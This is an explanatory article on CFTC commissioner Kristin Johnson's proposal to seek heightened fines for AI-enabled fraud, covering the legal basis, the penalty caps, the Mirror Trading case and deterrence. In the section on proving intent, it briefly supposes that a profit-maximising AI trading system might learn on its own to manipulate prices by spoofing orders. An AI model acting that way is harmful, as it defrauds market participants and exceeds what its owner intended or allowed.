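# Kristin N. Johnson's call for heightened penalties for AI-enabled fraud

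## What did Johnson propose?

Kristin N. Johnson, a law professor, was a commissioner of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from March 2022 to September 2025. The CFTC regulates futures, options and swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, crude oil or Bitcoin. From February 2024, Johnson argued that the agency should seek larger fines, which she called "heightened penalties", from people who intentionally use artificial intelligence (AI) to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade its rules. She was speaking for herself, not for the Commission. Her wording varied between speeches, so it is not clear whether she wanted a new regulation, an announced policy or tougher treatment of some cases.

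### The agency and its fines

Most of the CFTC's rules concern exchanges, clearinghouses and trading firms. In her last public appearance as a commissioner, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025), Johnson stressed that the agency does not supervise "spot" markets, where people buy the wheat or the Bitcoin itself. But it can punish fraud in those markets. In *Futureproofing Financial Markets*, Johnson (2024) traced that power to a 2010 amendment of the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The amendment outlawed deceptive schemes in connection with swaps, futures and any "contract of sale of any commodity in interstate commerce". That last phrase covers ordinary sales that involve no derivative, so the CFTC can sue a swindler who collects savings for a fake Bitcoin fund even though nobody licensed or inspected the fund.

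Such cases are a large part of the agency's work. Johnson (2023) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Finance* that the Commission had brought 133 digital asset cases by October 2023, only 30 of which involved the marketing or trading of derivatives. Of the 47 it brought in fiscal year 2023, 44 concerned fraud or manipulation.

When the CFTC wins a case, it can obtain a civil monetary penalty, a non-criminal fine paid to the government. Restitution, the money that goes back to victims, is separate. In her July 2025 remarks, *Artificial Intelligence In Financial Markets*, Johnson said the largest penalty in the agency's history was $1.7 billion, in the case of a South African company that took investors' money for a Bitcoin trading scheme. A court ordered the company's chief executive to pay more than $3.4 billion in total, about half of which was the penalty. The company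 had advertised an AI trading bot that did not exist, a kind of lie that regulators call AI washing.

Up to five commissioners lead the agency and decide by majority vote, so Johnson could not adopt a rule or impose a fine by herself. To make a rule, the commissioners publish a proposal, take public comments and vote on a final text. They discuss the resolution of enforcement cases with staff in closed meetings. Besides casting her own vote, Johnson could question staff, publish statements and sponsor the Market Risk Advisory Committee, a group of outsiders that she used to advance work on AI.

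In 2024 Johnson would have needed the support of two of her four colleagues. Three of the four left between February and May 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, leaving only the acting chair, Caroline Pham. Johnson told the Brookings audience that the Sunshine Act, a federal open-meetings law, then barred her from discussing matters of substance with Pham outside a formal meeting, which ruled out private persuasion.

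### The fraud she had in mind

Johnson's standard example was a theft by telephone. She described it in her October 2023 lecture, four months before she proposed any penalty, and again in early 2024. Fraudsters cloned the voice of a director at a Japanese company and called the manager of its Hong Kong branch, who knew the director's voice. The caller said an acquisition was pending and told the manager to transfer $35 million to a designated account. The manager had emails confirming the transaction, so he sent the money. *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (15 March 2024) describes both the calls and the emails as deepfakes, meaning AI-generated imitations of a real person or event.

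Police in the United Arab Emirates investigated this theft, which happened in early 2020. It was not a CFTC case. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* recounts that the theft came to light when a Forbes journalist found an Emirati request for evidence among US court papers. Accounts disagree on where it took place. Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly ‘Cloned’ Someone’s Voice* put the loss at a bank in the Emirates. Readers may confuse it with a later theft in Hong Kong, reported by Fortune (2024), in which an employee of the design firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues and paid out $25.6 million.

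The story illustrates what voice cloning can do, but it is a poor example of what the CFTC could punish, because the victim was a company and the thieves do not seem to have sold it any commodity or derivative. A closer match is "pig butchering", in which a criminal poses as a possible romantic partner and draws the victim into a sham investment. Johnson (2024) discussed it in *Building a Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets*, a statement of 25 January 2024 with almost the same title as her later speech to the New York City Bar Association. Americans reported $3.31 billion of losses to investment fraud in 2022. Cryptocurrency schemes, including pig butchering, accounted for $2.57 billion of that, up from $907 million a year earlier. Johnson expected deepfake video to make such scams more convincing, but these figures do not separate fraud that involved AI from fraud that did not.

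### The proposal by date

The January statement did not contain the proposal. Johnson wrote it to welcome a request for comment in which CFTC staff asked the public how firms were using AI. On enforcement, she said only that regulators must act "where necessary" against the new challenges.

In *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets*, a speech to the New York City Bar Association on 23 February, Johnson (2024) said that deterrence should have a central role in regulating AI. Early in the speech she encouraged the adoption of "regulation that imposes heightened penalties on bad actors". Later she called on the Commission to "consider introducing" such penalties for people who intentionally use AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade CFTC rules. She then proposed that using AI in fraud and other violations "may, in certain circumstances" warrant a larger fine. A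 regulation that imposes a penalty would leave the Commission less discretion than a statement that a penalty may be warranted, and she did not say which she preferred.

Besides heightened penalties, Johnson proposed a survey of how regulated firms use AI, a framework of broad principles for trading technology, and a task force drawn from the main federal financial regulators. In May she added an AI fraud task force within the CFTC to these proposals.

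Through the spring she mostly repeated the cautious version. In *The Potential, Promise, and Limitations of Integrating AI in Financial Markets*, delivered at New York University on 10 April, Johnson (2024) again asked the Commission to consider heightened penalties for intentional misuse. On 25 April she spoke to the Futures Industry Association, the trade body of the firms that the CFTC oversees, and listed penalties first among three interventions. She also explained to the association that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. This makes the word "intentionally" in her other statements important, because if the heightened penalty required intent, someone who recklessly let an AI system deceive customers could be liable for fraud and still escape the larger fine.

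Johnson used her firmest wording on 2 May, in a statement to the Technology Advisory Committee, one of the CFTC's panels of outside advisers. In the statement, *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI*, Johnson (2024) wrote that the Commission "should introduce" heightened penalties. She now offered a legal basis, the existing requirement that fines relate to the gravity of the violation, and pointed to a similar move by the Justice Department on criminal sentences. She also added a condition she had not stated in February, that a larger fine may be appropriate where AI makes an offence worse "by increasing its scope, sophistication, or potential damage". Under that test, a fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a brochure would presumably not face a larger fine. She added that penalties were not a cure-all.

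The next day she presented the proposal at a New York symposium hosted by Rutgers Law School and the law firm Sidley Austin, an event listed in the CFTC's *Commissioner Johnson to Give Remarks and Participate in Fireside Chat* (2024). She spoke about AI in decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run on blockchains without a central intermediary. According to The Block's *CFTC Commissioner Johnson proposes AI recommendations, looping in DeFi* (2024), she again limited the penalties to those who "intentionally" use AI to break the rules.

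On 5 December 2024, when CFTC staff issued an advisory on AI to regulated firms, Johnson changed both the form and the target of her request. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, Johnson (2024) asked for "a formal policy of enhancing penalties" for those who use cheap generative AI to lure vulnerable investors into deepfake investment schemes. Such schemes are much closer to the CFTC's usual caseload than a $35 million corporate theft. Later in the statement, she broadened the target again to anyone who misuses AI to commit fraud or evade CFTC regulations.

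The evidence Johnson cited in December did not fully support her request. To show that bad actors were developing more sophisticated threats with AI, she pointed to a $2.8 million judgment over a retail currency fund and a CFTC warning about scams that exploit public interest in AI trading. In the currency case, the complaint alleged that the defendants had misrepresented their use of AI. This is known as AI washing, and it can be done without any AI, so a penalty for *using* AI to defraud would not obviously apply to it.

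At Davos on 20 January 2025, Johnson (2025), in *Collaboration for the Intelligent Age*, repeated her calls for the two task forces but left out penalties. *Using AI To Combat Cybersecurity and Fraud Risks* (Johnson, 2025), a speech of 7 April that dealt at length with cloned voices and synthetic identities, also omitted them. She raised penalties again on 8 July at George Washington University, a date that Orrick's *CFTC Commissioner discusses AI in financial services* (2025) confirms. Beginning "I continue to call", she repeated the February passage almost word for word, including "may, in certain circumstances", but left out December's formal policy and the February line about regulation.

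Johnson did not repeat the proposal when she left the CFTC. In her prepared text for Brookings on 3 September, *Farewell Address Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2025), she warned that criminals will use AI for fraud, then recommended coordination among regulators, better information sharing, stronger crisis recovery, and attention to concentrated supply chains. Penalties did not come up in the questions afterwards either.

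### Rule, policy or discretion

Her words support three readings, and they would have had quite different effects.

The phrase "regulation that imposes heightened penalties" most naturally means a binding rule. The Commission would have had to draft the rule, define AI in it, take public comment and approve it by majority vote. Once in force, the rule would have bound later commissioners until they repealed it through the same process.

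A lighter option would be a published policy in which the Commission or its enforcement division announces that it treats the deliberate use of AI as a reason to seek a larger fine. The CFTC did something similar in October 2023, when it issued an advisory on setting penalties high enough to deter misconduct. Johnson cited that advisory in her May statement. Such a policy guides staff and warns offenders, but it does not bind a court, and a new Commission majority can drop it quickly.

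Case-by-case discretion would not require a new document. Commissioners would weigh the use of AI when deciding what to seek or accept in each case, and the phrase "may, in certain circumstances" describes little more than that.

Taken together, her statements best fit a published policy. She said repeatedly that bad actors "must be put on notice", which the Commission would not achieve by using its discretion quietly. In December she also presented her requests, including a formal policy, as steps the Commission could take immediately, whereas a rule has to go through public comment first. This is still an inference, and in July 2025, the last time she made the case, she returned to wording that could also fit quiet discretion or a rule.

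Johnson did not specify what the heightened penalties would be. Neither her published statements nor The Block's report of the May symposium contains a multiplier, a dollar amount or draft text. She did not say what baseline a heightened penalty would be measured against, or how much AI a scheme must involve before the larger fine applies. The second omission matters because she had told the New York lawyers in February that no single definition of AI exists across markets or jurisdictions.

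## Does existing law allow a larger fine because AI was used?

Existing law allows a larger fine, up to a limit. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC can seek more money for a graver violation, and the Act's penalty provisions don't stop it from considering what AI added to a fraud when judging gravity. But the Act caps every fine, and only Congress can raise the caps, apart from inflation adjustments. The CFTC could therefore have done much of what Johnson asked without new legislation, by treating AI as a reason to seek larger fines within the existing caps.

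### The argument from gravity

In her statement of 2 May 2024, Johnson read the Act as requiring that penalties relate to the gravity of the offence, citing 7 U.S.C. 9a(1) and 13a. She also cited the CFTC's enforcement manual, which makes gravity "the primary consideration" in setting a fine. The factors it lists for gravity include the nature and scope of the consequences and the impact on market integrity, customer protection and the Commission's "mission and priorities". She concluded that heightened penalties "may be appropriate" where AI increases the scope, sophistication or potential damage of an offence.

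Her test therefore depends on how the AI affected the fraud rather than whether it was used. For example, a swindler who clones a broker's voice and uses it to call 10,000 of the broker's customers has used AI to widen the fraud.

Her citations do not fully support her conclusion. Section 9a(1), printed in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information*, requires the CFTC to "consider the appropriateness of such penalty to the gravity of the violation". The commissioners decide how much weight to give gravity, and the requirement applies only to fines the CFTC sets itself. Section 13a has a similar clause, but it covers only "registered entities", such as exchanges and clearinghouses, and the people who work for them, so it would not apply to someone running a fake Bitcoin fund. The CFTC can also sue such a person in federal court, but section 13a-1, which governs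 fines set by courts, does not mention gravity.

This gap probably makes little difference, because Section 13a-1 lets the judge set the amount and consider how serious the fraud was. CFTC staff apply their own guidance when they decide what fine to request. In May 2020 the CFTC (2020) told them to put the gravity of the violation first and to seek fines that deter both the offender and others. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the factors staff weigh include the number and duration of the violations, efforts to conceal them, harm to victims and intent. A deepfake that hides a fraudster's identity fits easily under concealment, although the list does not name AI.

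Double counting is a harder problem. If AI brings a fraudster ten times as many victims, he takes more money, and a fine based on that amount already rises. Adding a further increase for the "scope" AI gave him would penalize him twice for the same harm. The increase makes more sense when the amount taken is small relative to the danger, for example when police stop a deepfake scheme before many people have paid.

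### How high a fine can go

For fraud, the cap on each violation is a fixed sum or three times the offender's monetary gain, whichever is greater. The fixed sums in the statute are out of date because the CFTC adjusts them for inflation. The current amounts, given below, date from January 2025 and apply to violations since November 2015. They come from *Inflation-adjusted civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget director, told agencies to keep the 2025 figures because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data.

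| Who sets the fine | Who pays it | Cap per violation, including fraud | Cap per violation for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Anyone except a registered entity | $206,244 or triple the gain | $1,487,712 or triple the gain |
| The Commission | A registered entity or its staff | $1,136,100 | $1,487,712 |
| A federal court | Anyone | $227,220 or triple the gain | $1,487,712 or triple the gain |

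Suppose a fraudster gains $2 million from a single violation and the CFTC sues in federal court. The fine is capped at $6 million, because triple the gain is far more than the fixed sum. If the CFTC would normally ask for $2 million, existing law lets it ask for $4 million because the fraudster used deepfakes. But if the fraud already justified a $6 million fine without the deepfakes, the CFTC cannot ask for more unless Congress changes the Act.

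The cap is less rigid than this example suggests, because it applies to each violation. Willkie, a law firm, notes that the CFTC's enforcement staff have considerable discretion over how many violations to count. Suppose the same $2 million came from 50 investors who paid $40,000 each, and the court treated each sale as a separate violation. Triple the gain on each sale is $120,000, so the larger fixed sum of $227,220 applies, and the total cap for 50 violations is about $11.4 million. An agency that wanted a larger fine for a mass deepfake fraud could therefore get some of the increase by counting each victim as a separate violation, without mentioning AI.

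Courts also review fines that fall below the cap. In the 1990s, R&W Technical Services sold software to people who wanted to trade futures, and the CFTC charged it with fraudulent advertising. An administrative judge fined the company $7.125 million, three times its gross revenue, and the Commission cut that to $2.375 million. In *R&W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the finding of fraud but held that even the reduced penalty was not reasonable in light of the violations. The court explained in a later opinion that the Commission should have heard evidence that customers were satisfied with the software. A larger fine for using AI would face the same kind of review, so the Commission would need to show what the AI did in the particular case.

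Another appeal suggests how the Commission could justify a larger fine when AI was used. The Commission had fined Miller $350,000. It started from an earlier, similar case and increased the fine because his misconduct had lasted longer and because inflation had weakened the deterrent effect of a $200,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit (2006) accepted this reasoning and said that setting a penalty is a matter of discretion, not a formula. For AI-enabled fraud, the Commission could likewise start from the fine for a comparable fraud committed without AI and explain the increase. This would also provide the baseline that Johnson's proposal lacks.

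The Commission could not double the caps for AI-enabled fraud. Congress has doubled them for one kind of misconduct, in section 9a(4) of the U.S. Code, under which a clearing organisation that knowingly or recklessly evades the rules on clearing swaps faces twice the usual penalty. In July 2025 Johnson correctly observed that "our statutes provide for heightened civil monetary penalties" in many instances, but Congress made the choice wherever a statute raises the maximum, as it does for evasion of the clearing rules and for manipulation.

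### Mirror Trading International and AI washing

The largest fine in the CFTC's history came from a case in which the defendants claimed to use AI but didn't. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, took at least 29,421 Bitcoin from the public, including at least 23,000 people in the United States. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order for Final Judgment by Default* (2023), the company and its founder, Cornelius Steynberg, told investors that an AI trading bot earned them 10% a month and had lost money on only one day.

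In reality, the company put only about 1,847 of the Bitcoin into its trading account, where it lost money overall. Steynberg placed many of the trades by hand on a mobile device. The profitable account statements shown to investors came from a simulated account, with the losing trades deleted. Some investors received "profits" that were other investors' deposits.

Steynberg's penalty of $1,733,838,372 equaled the restitution he owed, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023). The company settled later that year. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Restitution and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) required it to pay the same sum in restitution but imposed no penalty, and another CFTC announcement (2023) confirms that the record fine was Steynberg's. Johnson was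 therefore slightly wrong when she said in July 2025 that the Commission had obtained the penalty against the company.

The court could justify the amount without pointing to AI. BehindMLM, a website that covers multilevel marketing, quotes the court's reasons in *CFTC secures $3.4 bill def. judgment against MTI's Steynberg*, and they would suit any large fraud: repeated violations of the core anti-fraud provisions, heavy losses, and false statements over several years. The court could probably have set a higher fine, too. If Steynberg's gain was the full value of the Bitcoin, the triple-gain cap was about $5.2 billion, three times the fine. But he never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the fine, and the case is weak evidence of what a court would do if someone had.

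Under Johnson's wording, his lies about AI would not have brought him a heightened penalty, because the wording covers only the *use* of AI and the consent order found that no bot was trading successfully for investors. Her May 2024 test gives the same result, because AI that does not exist cannot make a fraud larger or more sophisticated. The best argument for including AI washing is that the promise of AI may have drawn in people who would have ignored an ordinary currency fund, but the law already punishes persuasive lies, such as a fund's invention of a brilliant human trader. Johnson said in July 2025 that many cases involving bad actors and AI were "garden variety fraud with an AI white-label".

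A single scheme can involve both AI washing and AI-enabled fraud. If a promoter uses deepfake videos of celebrities to advertise a nonexistent AI trading bot, the false claim about the bot is AI washing and the use of deepfakes is AI-enabled fraud. Only the deepfakes would support a heightened penalty under Johnson's test.

### Proving intent

The CFTC must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, to win a fraud case under Regulation 180.1, its main anti-fraud rule. Johnson told the Futures Industry Association in April 2024 that AI may make this harder. She quoted *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Michael Barr, Michael Wellman and others, which argues that manipulation law depends on intent, while an algorithm that develops on its own has no mental state directly attributable to its designer. A trading system told only to maximise profit might learn to move prices by placing and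 cancelling large orders, even if its owner never wanted this or knew about it.

If intent is hard to prove in AI cases, a fine for *intentional* use of AI will be hard to impose.

The difficulty of proving intent arguably belongs mostly to autonomous trading, whereas Johnson's standard examples were cloned voices and fake investment schemes. In those schemes, someone has to choose the victim, the voice and the bank account, and these choices are evidence of intent. Johnson also discusses Navinder Singh Sarao, a London futures trader who used a program to flood the Chicago Mercantile Exchange with sell orders he did not mean to carry out, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. The court found his intent in his messages to the programmers, including a request to make the program workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". Someone who instructs a modern AI system may leave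 a similar record in the prompts. But Sarao's program was a conventional tool built to his instructions, so his case does not show how a court would treat a system that learned to spoof by itself.

Recklessness, which is also enough under Regulation 180.1, means conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very hard to believe the person did not know what he was doing. According to the order against Steynberg, one provision on fraud by operators of commodity pools, which are collective trading funds, requires neither intent nor recklessness. Because the larger fine requires intent, Johnson's proposal would increase the punishment in cases where intent is easier to prove, but would not change the hardest AI cases.

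Her phrase "intentionally uses AI" leaves open whether the intent must extend to the technology as well as to the fraud. A criminal who buys a ready-made scam kit clearly intends to defraud, but he may not know that AI generates the voices in it.

### A technology-neutral Act

In July 2025 Johnson praised the Act's anti-fraud provisions as "intentionally technology-neutral", meaning that they apply the same rule whatever tools the offender used. She said this had allowed the CFTC to pursue misconduct involving AI with its existing powers. Later in the speech she asked for heightened penalties for using AI.

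The two positions are in tension. Suppose one gang employs 50 people to telephone pensioners and another uses a voice-cloning program to make the calls, and each steals $2 million by telling the same lies. A technology-neutral law would appear to fine them equally, while a heightened penalty for using AI would make the second gang pay more.

Johnson could answer that neutrality applies to what counts as fraud, and that the size of a fine has always depended on the facts. Under her May 2024 test, the second gang would pay a larger fine only if the program made its fraud worse, perhaps by making each call harder to recognise as fake. If the human callers were just as convincing and reached as many people, the fines would be equal.

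This answer is a good one, but it narrows the proposal. If the larger fine depends only on scope, sophistication and damage, the CFTC can already impose it under its general guidance, and mentioning AI adds only a public warning. A fine that rises simply because AI was used would no longer be technology-neutral. The "mission and priorities" factor in the manual may offer a way around this, since the Commission could declare AI fraud a priority and treat it as more serious for that reason. Johnson quoted the factor but did not develop that argument.

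Johnson drew on a speech by Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official at the Justice Department, who compared AI with a firearm. Monaco gave the speech, *Remarks on the Promise and Peril of AI*, at Oxford on 14 February 2024, nine days before Johnson first made her proposal. Criminal law has long punished offenders more severely for using guns because guns make crimes more dangerous, and Monaco argued that AI can do the same. In the passage that Johnson quoted, Monaco promised that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for offences "made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". Monaco also said the department would ask for reforms if the existing sentencing enhancements proved inadequate.

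The comparison shows that American law sometimes ties a penalty to a particular tool. It is less useful as a precedent for the CFTC, because Congress and the US Sentencing Commission wrote the firearm provisions, and an agency cannot use them to exceed a statutory cap on civil fines. Carrying a gun also almost always makes a robbery more dangerous, while AI may do no more than improve the grammar of a fraudulent message. Monaco allowed for this with the word "significantly", which sets a higher bar than Johnson's test.

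Monaco's plan covered what prosecutors would ask for and did not itself change the sentencing rules. She left office in January 2025 when the administration changed, and her successors were free to drop the plan. Some members of Congress later proposed a bill called the AI Fraud Deterrence Act.

### Which guidance still applies

The law Johnson relied on has not changed, but the CFTC has replaced some of the staff guidance around it. She quoted the gravity factors from the enforcement manual. National Law Review's *CFTC Releases New Guidance Regarding Civil Monetary Penalties* explains that the agency added its 2020 penalty guidance to the manual to supplement guidelines from 1994. She also relied on the October 2023 advisory on deterrent penalties.

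In February 2025 the enforcement division issued an advisory on self-reporting, cooperation and remediation. Henderson (2026), in *CFTC Division Of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy*, describes it as a grid that gave offenders discounts of up to 55% based on how fully they had reported their misconduct and helped investigators. After 15 months, the CFTC's *New Division of Enforcement Policy on Cooperation* (2026), dated 19 May, rescinded the advisory and announced that a new enforcement manual would follow.

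Neither change appears to remove the guidance that Johnson needed. The 2026 policy describes itself as the exclusive policy on self-reporting, cooperation and remediation. It tells staff how much to take off a "good-faith calculated penalty", but not how to calculate that penalty. On the most natural reading, the 2020 gravity factors and the October 2023 advisory still govern that calculation, at least until the new manual appears. Against this reading, the policy says that the February 2025 advisory replaced "all previously announced policies", including statements in the manual, but the context suggests that this means policies on cooperation.

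The new discounts could easily cancel any increase in the fine for using AI. Staff can recommend a reduction of up to 75% for offenders who report themselves in good faith, cooperate fully, compensate their victims and fix what went wrong, even where aggravating factors rule out closing the case without charges. In the earlier hypothetical, where AI raised the fine from $2 million to $4 million, a 50% discount would bring it back to $2 million and the maximum discount would cut it to $1 million. Few people who run deepfake scams are likely to turn themselves in, so the discounts matter more for established firms. The policy's list of aggravating circumstances includes intentional misconduct by senior management and "particularly egregious aggregate harm", but not the use of AI.

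## Would larger fines deter AI-enabled fraud?

Larger fines would probably deter few of the criminals Johnson described. A fine discourages fraud only if the offender expects to pay it, and people who run fake investment schemes are often abroad or have nothing left when the CFTC wins its case. Firms with money and a reputation in the United States have more to fear, but they are not the usual source of deepfake scams. Research also suggests that a higher chance of punishment deters better than a heavier one, and since 2024 the CFTC has lost staff and brought far fewer cases.

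### Johnson's argument

Johnson made her fullest case for heavier penalties on 2 May 2024. Quoting a Treasury report, she said generative AI can "reduce the cost, complexity, and time" needed to exploit weaknesses in digital systems. If deception costs less while the fine stays the same, fraud becomes more profitable. She wanted the Commission to set penalties so that "AI-enabled misconduct is not worth the risk", and she cited a warning in the October 2023 advisory that offenders must not see fines as a cost of doing business.

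That advisory is meant to serve both general and specific deterrence. General deterrence discourages other people from offending. A large fine on one deepfake promoter deters other promoters only if they hear about it and believe they could be next, which is why Johnson wanted to put bad actors "on notice". But she never said how much larger the fines would be, so would-be offenders had little basis for judging the risk. Specific deterrence discourages the punished offender from doing it again. Courts also ban offenders from trading for this reason, though a ban has little effect on a fraudster who never had a licence.

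On 5 December 2024, Johnson said that larger penalties "will stymie the proliferation of misconduct", but in the next paragraph she said only that they "may serve as a deterrent". She cited no research on deterrence in either statement.

### How large the fine would have to be

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, an offender compares his expected gain with the fine multiplied by the chance that he will have to pay it. Fraud stops being worthwhile when:

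chance of paying × fine > gain

A hypothetical fraudster who expects to gain $1 million and has a 10% chance of paying a fine would break even if the fine were $10 million, because 10% of $10 million is $1 million. The triple-gain ceiling limits the fine to $3 million, which would cost him $300,000 on average and leave him $700,000 ahead.

| Hypothetical case | Gain | Chance of paying | Break-even fine | Triple-gain ceiling |
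|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $3 million |
| AI halves the chance of paying | $1 million | 5% | $20 million | $3 million |
| AI also doubles the gain | $2 million | 5% | $40 million | $6 million |
| Better enforcement | $1 million | 33.3% | $3 million | $3 million |

A fine of three times the gain makes fraud unprofitable only if the offender has more than a one-in-three chance of paying, whether he steals $1 million or $100 million. Requiring restitution whenever he pays the fine lowers that threshold to one in four, because an offender who stole $1 million would then stand to lose $4 million. Counting each victim as a separate violation can help more. With 50 victims, the total cap would again be about $11.4 million, enough to deter a $1 million fraud at a 10% chance of paying but not at 5%.

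The CFTC must win a case against a fraudster and then collect the money. If it identifies and successfully sues four fraudsters in ten, then collects from one in four of those, a fraudster has a 10% chance of paying. AI could reduce the share who are identified and sued by disguising callers or making fake account statements more convincing. Johnson said in May 2024 that AI may make fraud "even more difficult to detect and identify". But AI could also increase that share, because a scammer who uses it to reach thousands of people gives more people a reason to complain.

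### Steering offenders away from AI

A heightened penalty that did not stop a fraud might still have a smaller benefit if it persuaded the offender to commit the fraud without AI. Johnson's wording in May, that bad actors must be "sufficiently deterred from using AI as a weapon", fits this narrower aim.

Suppose a fraudster would earn $1 million without AI and face a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, leaving him an average of $900,000. With AI he would earn $1.2 million. If the chance of a fine stays at 10%, any fine above $3 million would make using AI less profitable on average. Existing law allows the CFTC to fine him up to $3.6 million on a $1.2 million gain, so it could already deter him from using AI.

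The result changes if AI gives the fraudster a bigger advantage. If AI halves his chance of paying the fine, the fine has to exceed $6 million. If his chance of paying stays the same but AI doubles his gain to $2 million, the fine has to exceed $11 million. The $6 million ceiling is too low in both cases, so the extra penalty works best when AI gives him little advantage. He could also keep using AI and hide it, since a victim may never learn whether the voice on the telephone was real.

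### Certainty and severity

In Becker's basic model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on policing and imprisonment, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns street crime, where people often act on impulse. Fraudsters plan, so they may pay more attention to fines, but they can also avoid enforcement, for example by operating from a country that will not help the CFTC.

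Studies of financial and corporate offences are more relevant, though none tests larger fines for AI-enabled fraud. Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal (2011) compared American companies by their distance from offices of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and by how active the SEC had been in their area. Companies that were closer, or in areas with more past enforcement, were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. This suggests that visible enforcement deters misconduct, but companies in different places may also have differed in other ways. The study did not test whether larger fines deter misconduct.

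In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Sally Simpson and colleagues pooled studies of laws, punishments and regulatory programmes aimed at companies. They found the clearest effect where authorities combined several measures, and no consistent effect from punishment alone. These findings probably apply better to a trading firm, which has compliance staff and expects inspections, than to a gang running a fake Bitcoin fund.

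David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet (1995) tested whether prison deters white-collar offenders from reoffending (specific deterrence) by following 742 people convicted in US federal courts. They compared offenders who went to prison with others who had a similar likelihood of going but did not. Over ten and a half years, prison had no detectable effect on whether they were arrested again. The study tested prison rather than fines, and arrests miss undiscovered fraud, but it gives little reason to expect harsher penalties to do much to prevent reoffending.

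### Fines that nobody pays

At the end of September 2025, offenders owed the CFTC $3.25 billion in penalties, fines and fees. The agency did not expect to collect $3.23 billion of that, or more than 99%, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). Offenders who pay drop out of the total, while those who don't can stay in it for years, so the 99% figure is not the share of all fines that go unpaid. A few very large judgments can also make up most of the total. Steynberg's $1.7 billion fine in the Mirror Trading International case would account for more than half of it, if that fine is still included.

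The CFTC did collect $910.6 million in fines, penalties and forfeitures that year. Nearly all of it seems to have come from debts the agency already expected to recover, since the value of its collectible debts fell by $929.7 million in the same period. Its debtors appear to fall into two groups: those who can pay and do, and those from whom it expects almost nothing. Doubling the fine would change little for the second group.

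Those figures leave out restitution. The CFTC routinely warns victims that a restitution order may not recover their money, because the wrongdoer may not have enough left.

The CFTC's largest judgments of 2025 were against foreign defendants, Paul, Weiss reported, though it is hard to say how often retail fraudsters are abroad or insolvent. In a case about binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price, a court ordered five foreign companies and three foreign citizens to pay a $338.7 million fine and $112.9 million in restitution. This was a default judgment, meaning the defendants did not contest the case, and it came about six years after the CFTC sued. Another default judgment required two foreign nationals who had falsely claimed to run an automated trading program to pay a $96.5 million fine and just over $32 million in disgorgement, the surrender of ill-gotten gains.

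Both fines were about three times the other sum, which suggests the courts had already reached the triple-gain ceiling. If so, a heightened penalty could not have increased either fine, even if the defendants had used sophisticated AI. Criminal prosecution probably did more in the binary options case, where two defendants had received prison sentences of 20 years and five and a half years for largely the same conduct.

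Cryptocurrency investment scams, including the pig butchering schemes Johnson discussed, are even harder to deter with fines. Criminal organisations based in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on reports to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The trafficked workers who send the messages aren't free to stop for fear of a CFTC fine, and the people who profit are hard for American courts to reach.

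### Fewer staff and fewer cases

The chance of being caught also depends on how many investigators there are. The CFTC says its full-time-equivalent staff fell from about 708 to 556 during fiscal year 2025. Since 2024, its enforcement division has shrunk from 140 people to 105 and the division's budget has fallen from $64 million to $47 million, according to *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action*, from Senator Reed's office.

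Enforcement fell more sharply than staffing. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted a Reuters analysis that counted 58 CFTC enforcement actions and $17.1 billion in monetary relief in fiscal year 2024. In the 12 months after the change of administration, the agency brought 11 actions and obtained less than $1 billion. Less than $10 million of that came from cases the new leadership had filed.

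The drop in money exaggerates the change, because one case, against the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accounted for $12.7 billion of the 2024 total. The number of cases is a better guide. The CFTC brought nearly 80% fewer actions in 2025 than its average over the previous decade, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). Reed's office counted one newly filed action in 2025 and one in 2026. The counts probably differ because they include different things, but all show a steep fall.

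Fewer CFTC cases overall would matter little for deterring fraud if the agency were bringing more fraud cases. By May 2025 it had closed about half of its open matters, which Acting Chair Pham said would free staff to catch fraudsters. More than a dozen of the closed matters had been open for over 15 years, according to *Shifting Enforcement Priorities At The CFTC And The SEC* (2026) by Wheeler, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner. But Wheeler could find only one new enforcement action, compared with a steady stream of retail fraud cases in earlier years. Having few commissioners did not fully explain the drop, since the CFTC also had only two in late 2021 and early 2022 and still brought many fraud cases.

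Joe Konizeski, a former CFTC enforcement lawyer, told NPR that staff shortages had led the agency to drop a currency fraud case against a company accused of taking millions from its users. The CFTC forced him out in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. The agency told NPR it was on track to hire roughly 100 people by the end of 2026, and its staffing has risen slightly this year.

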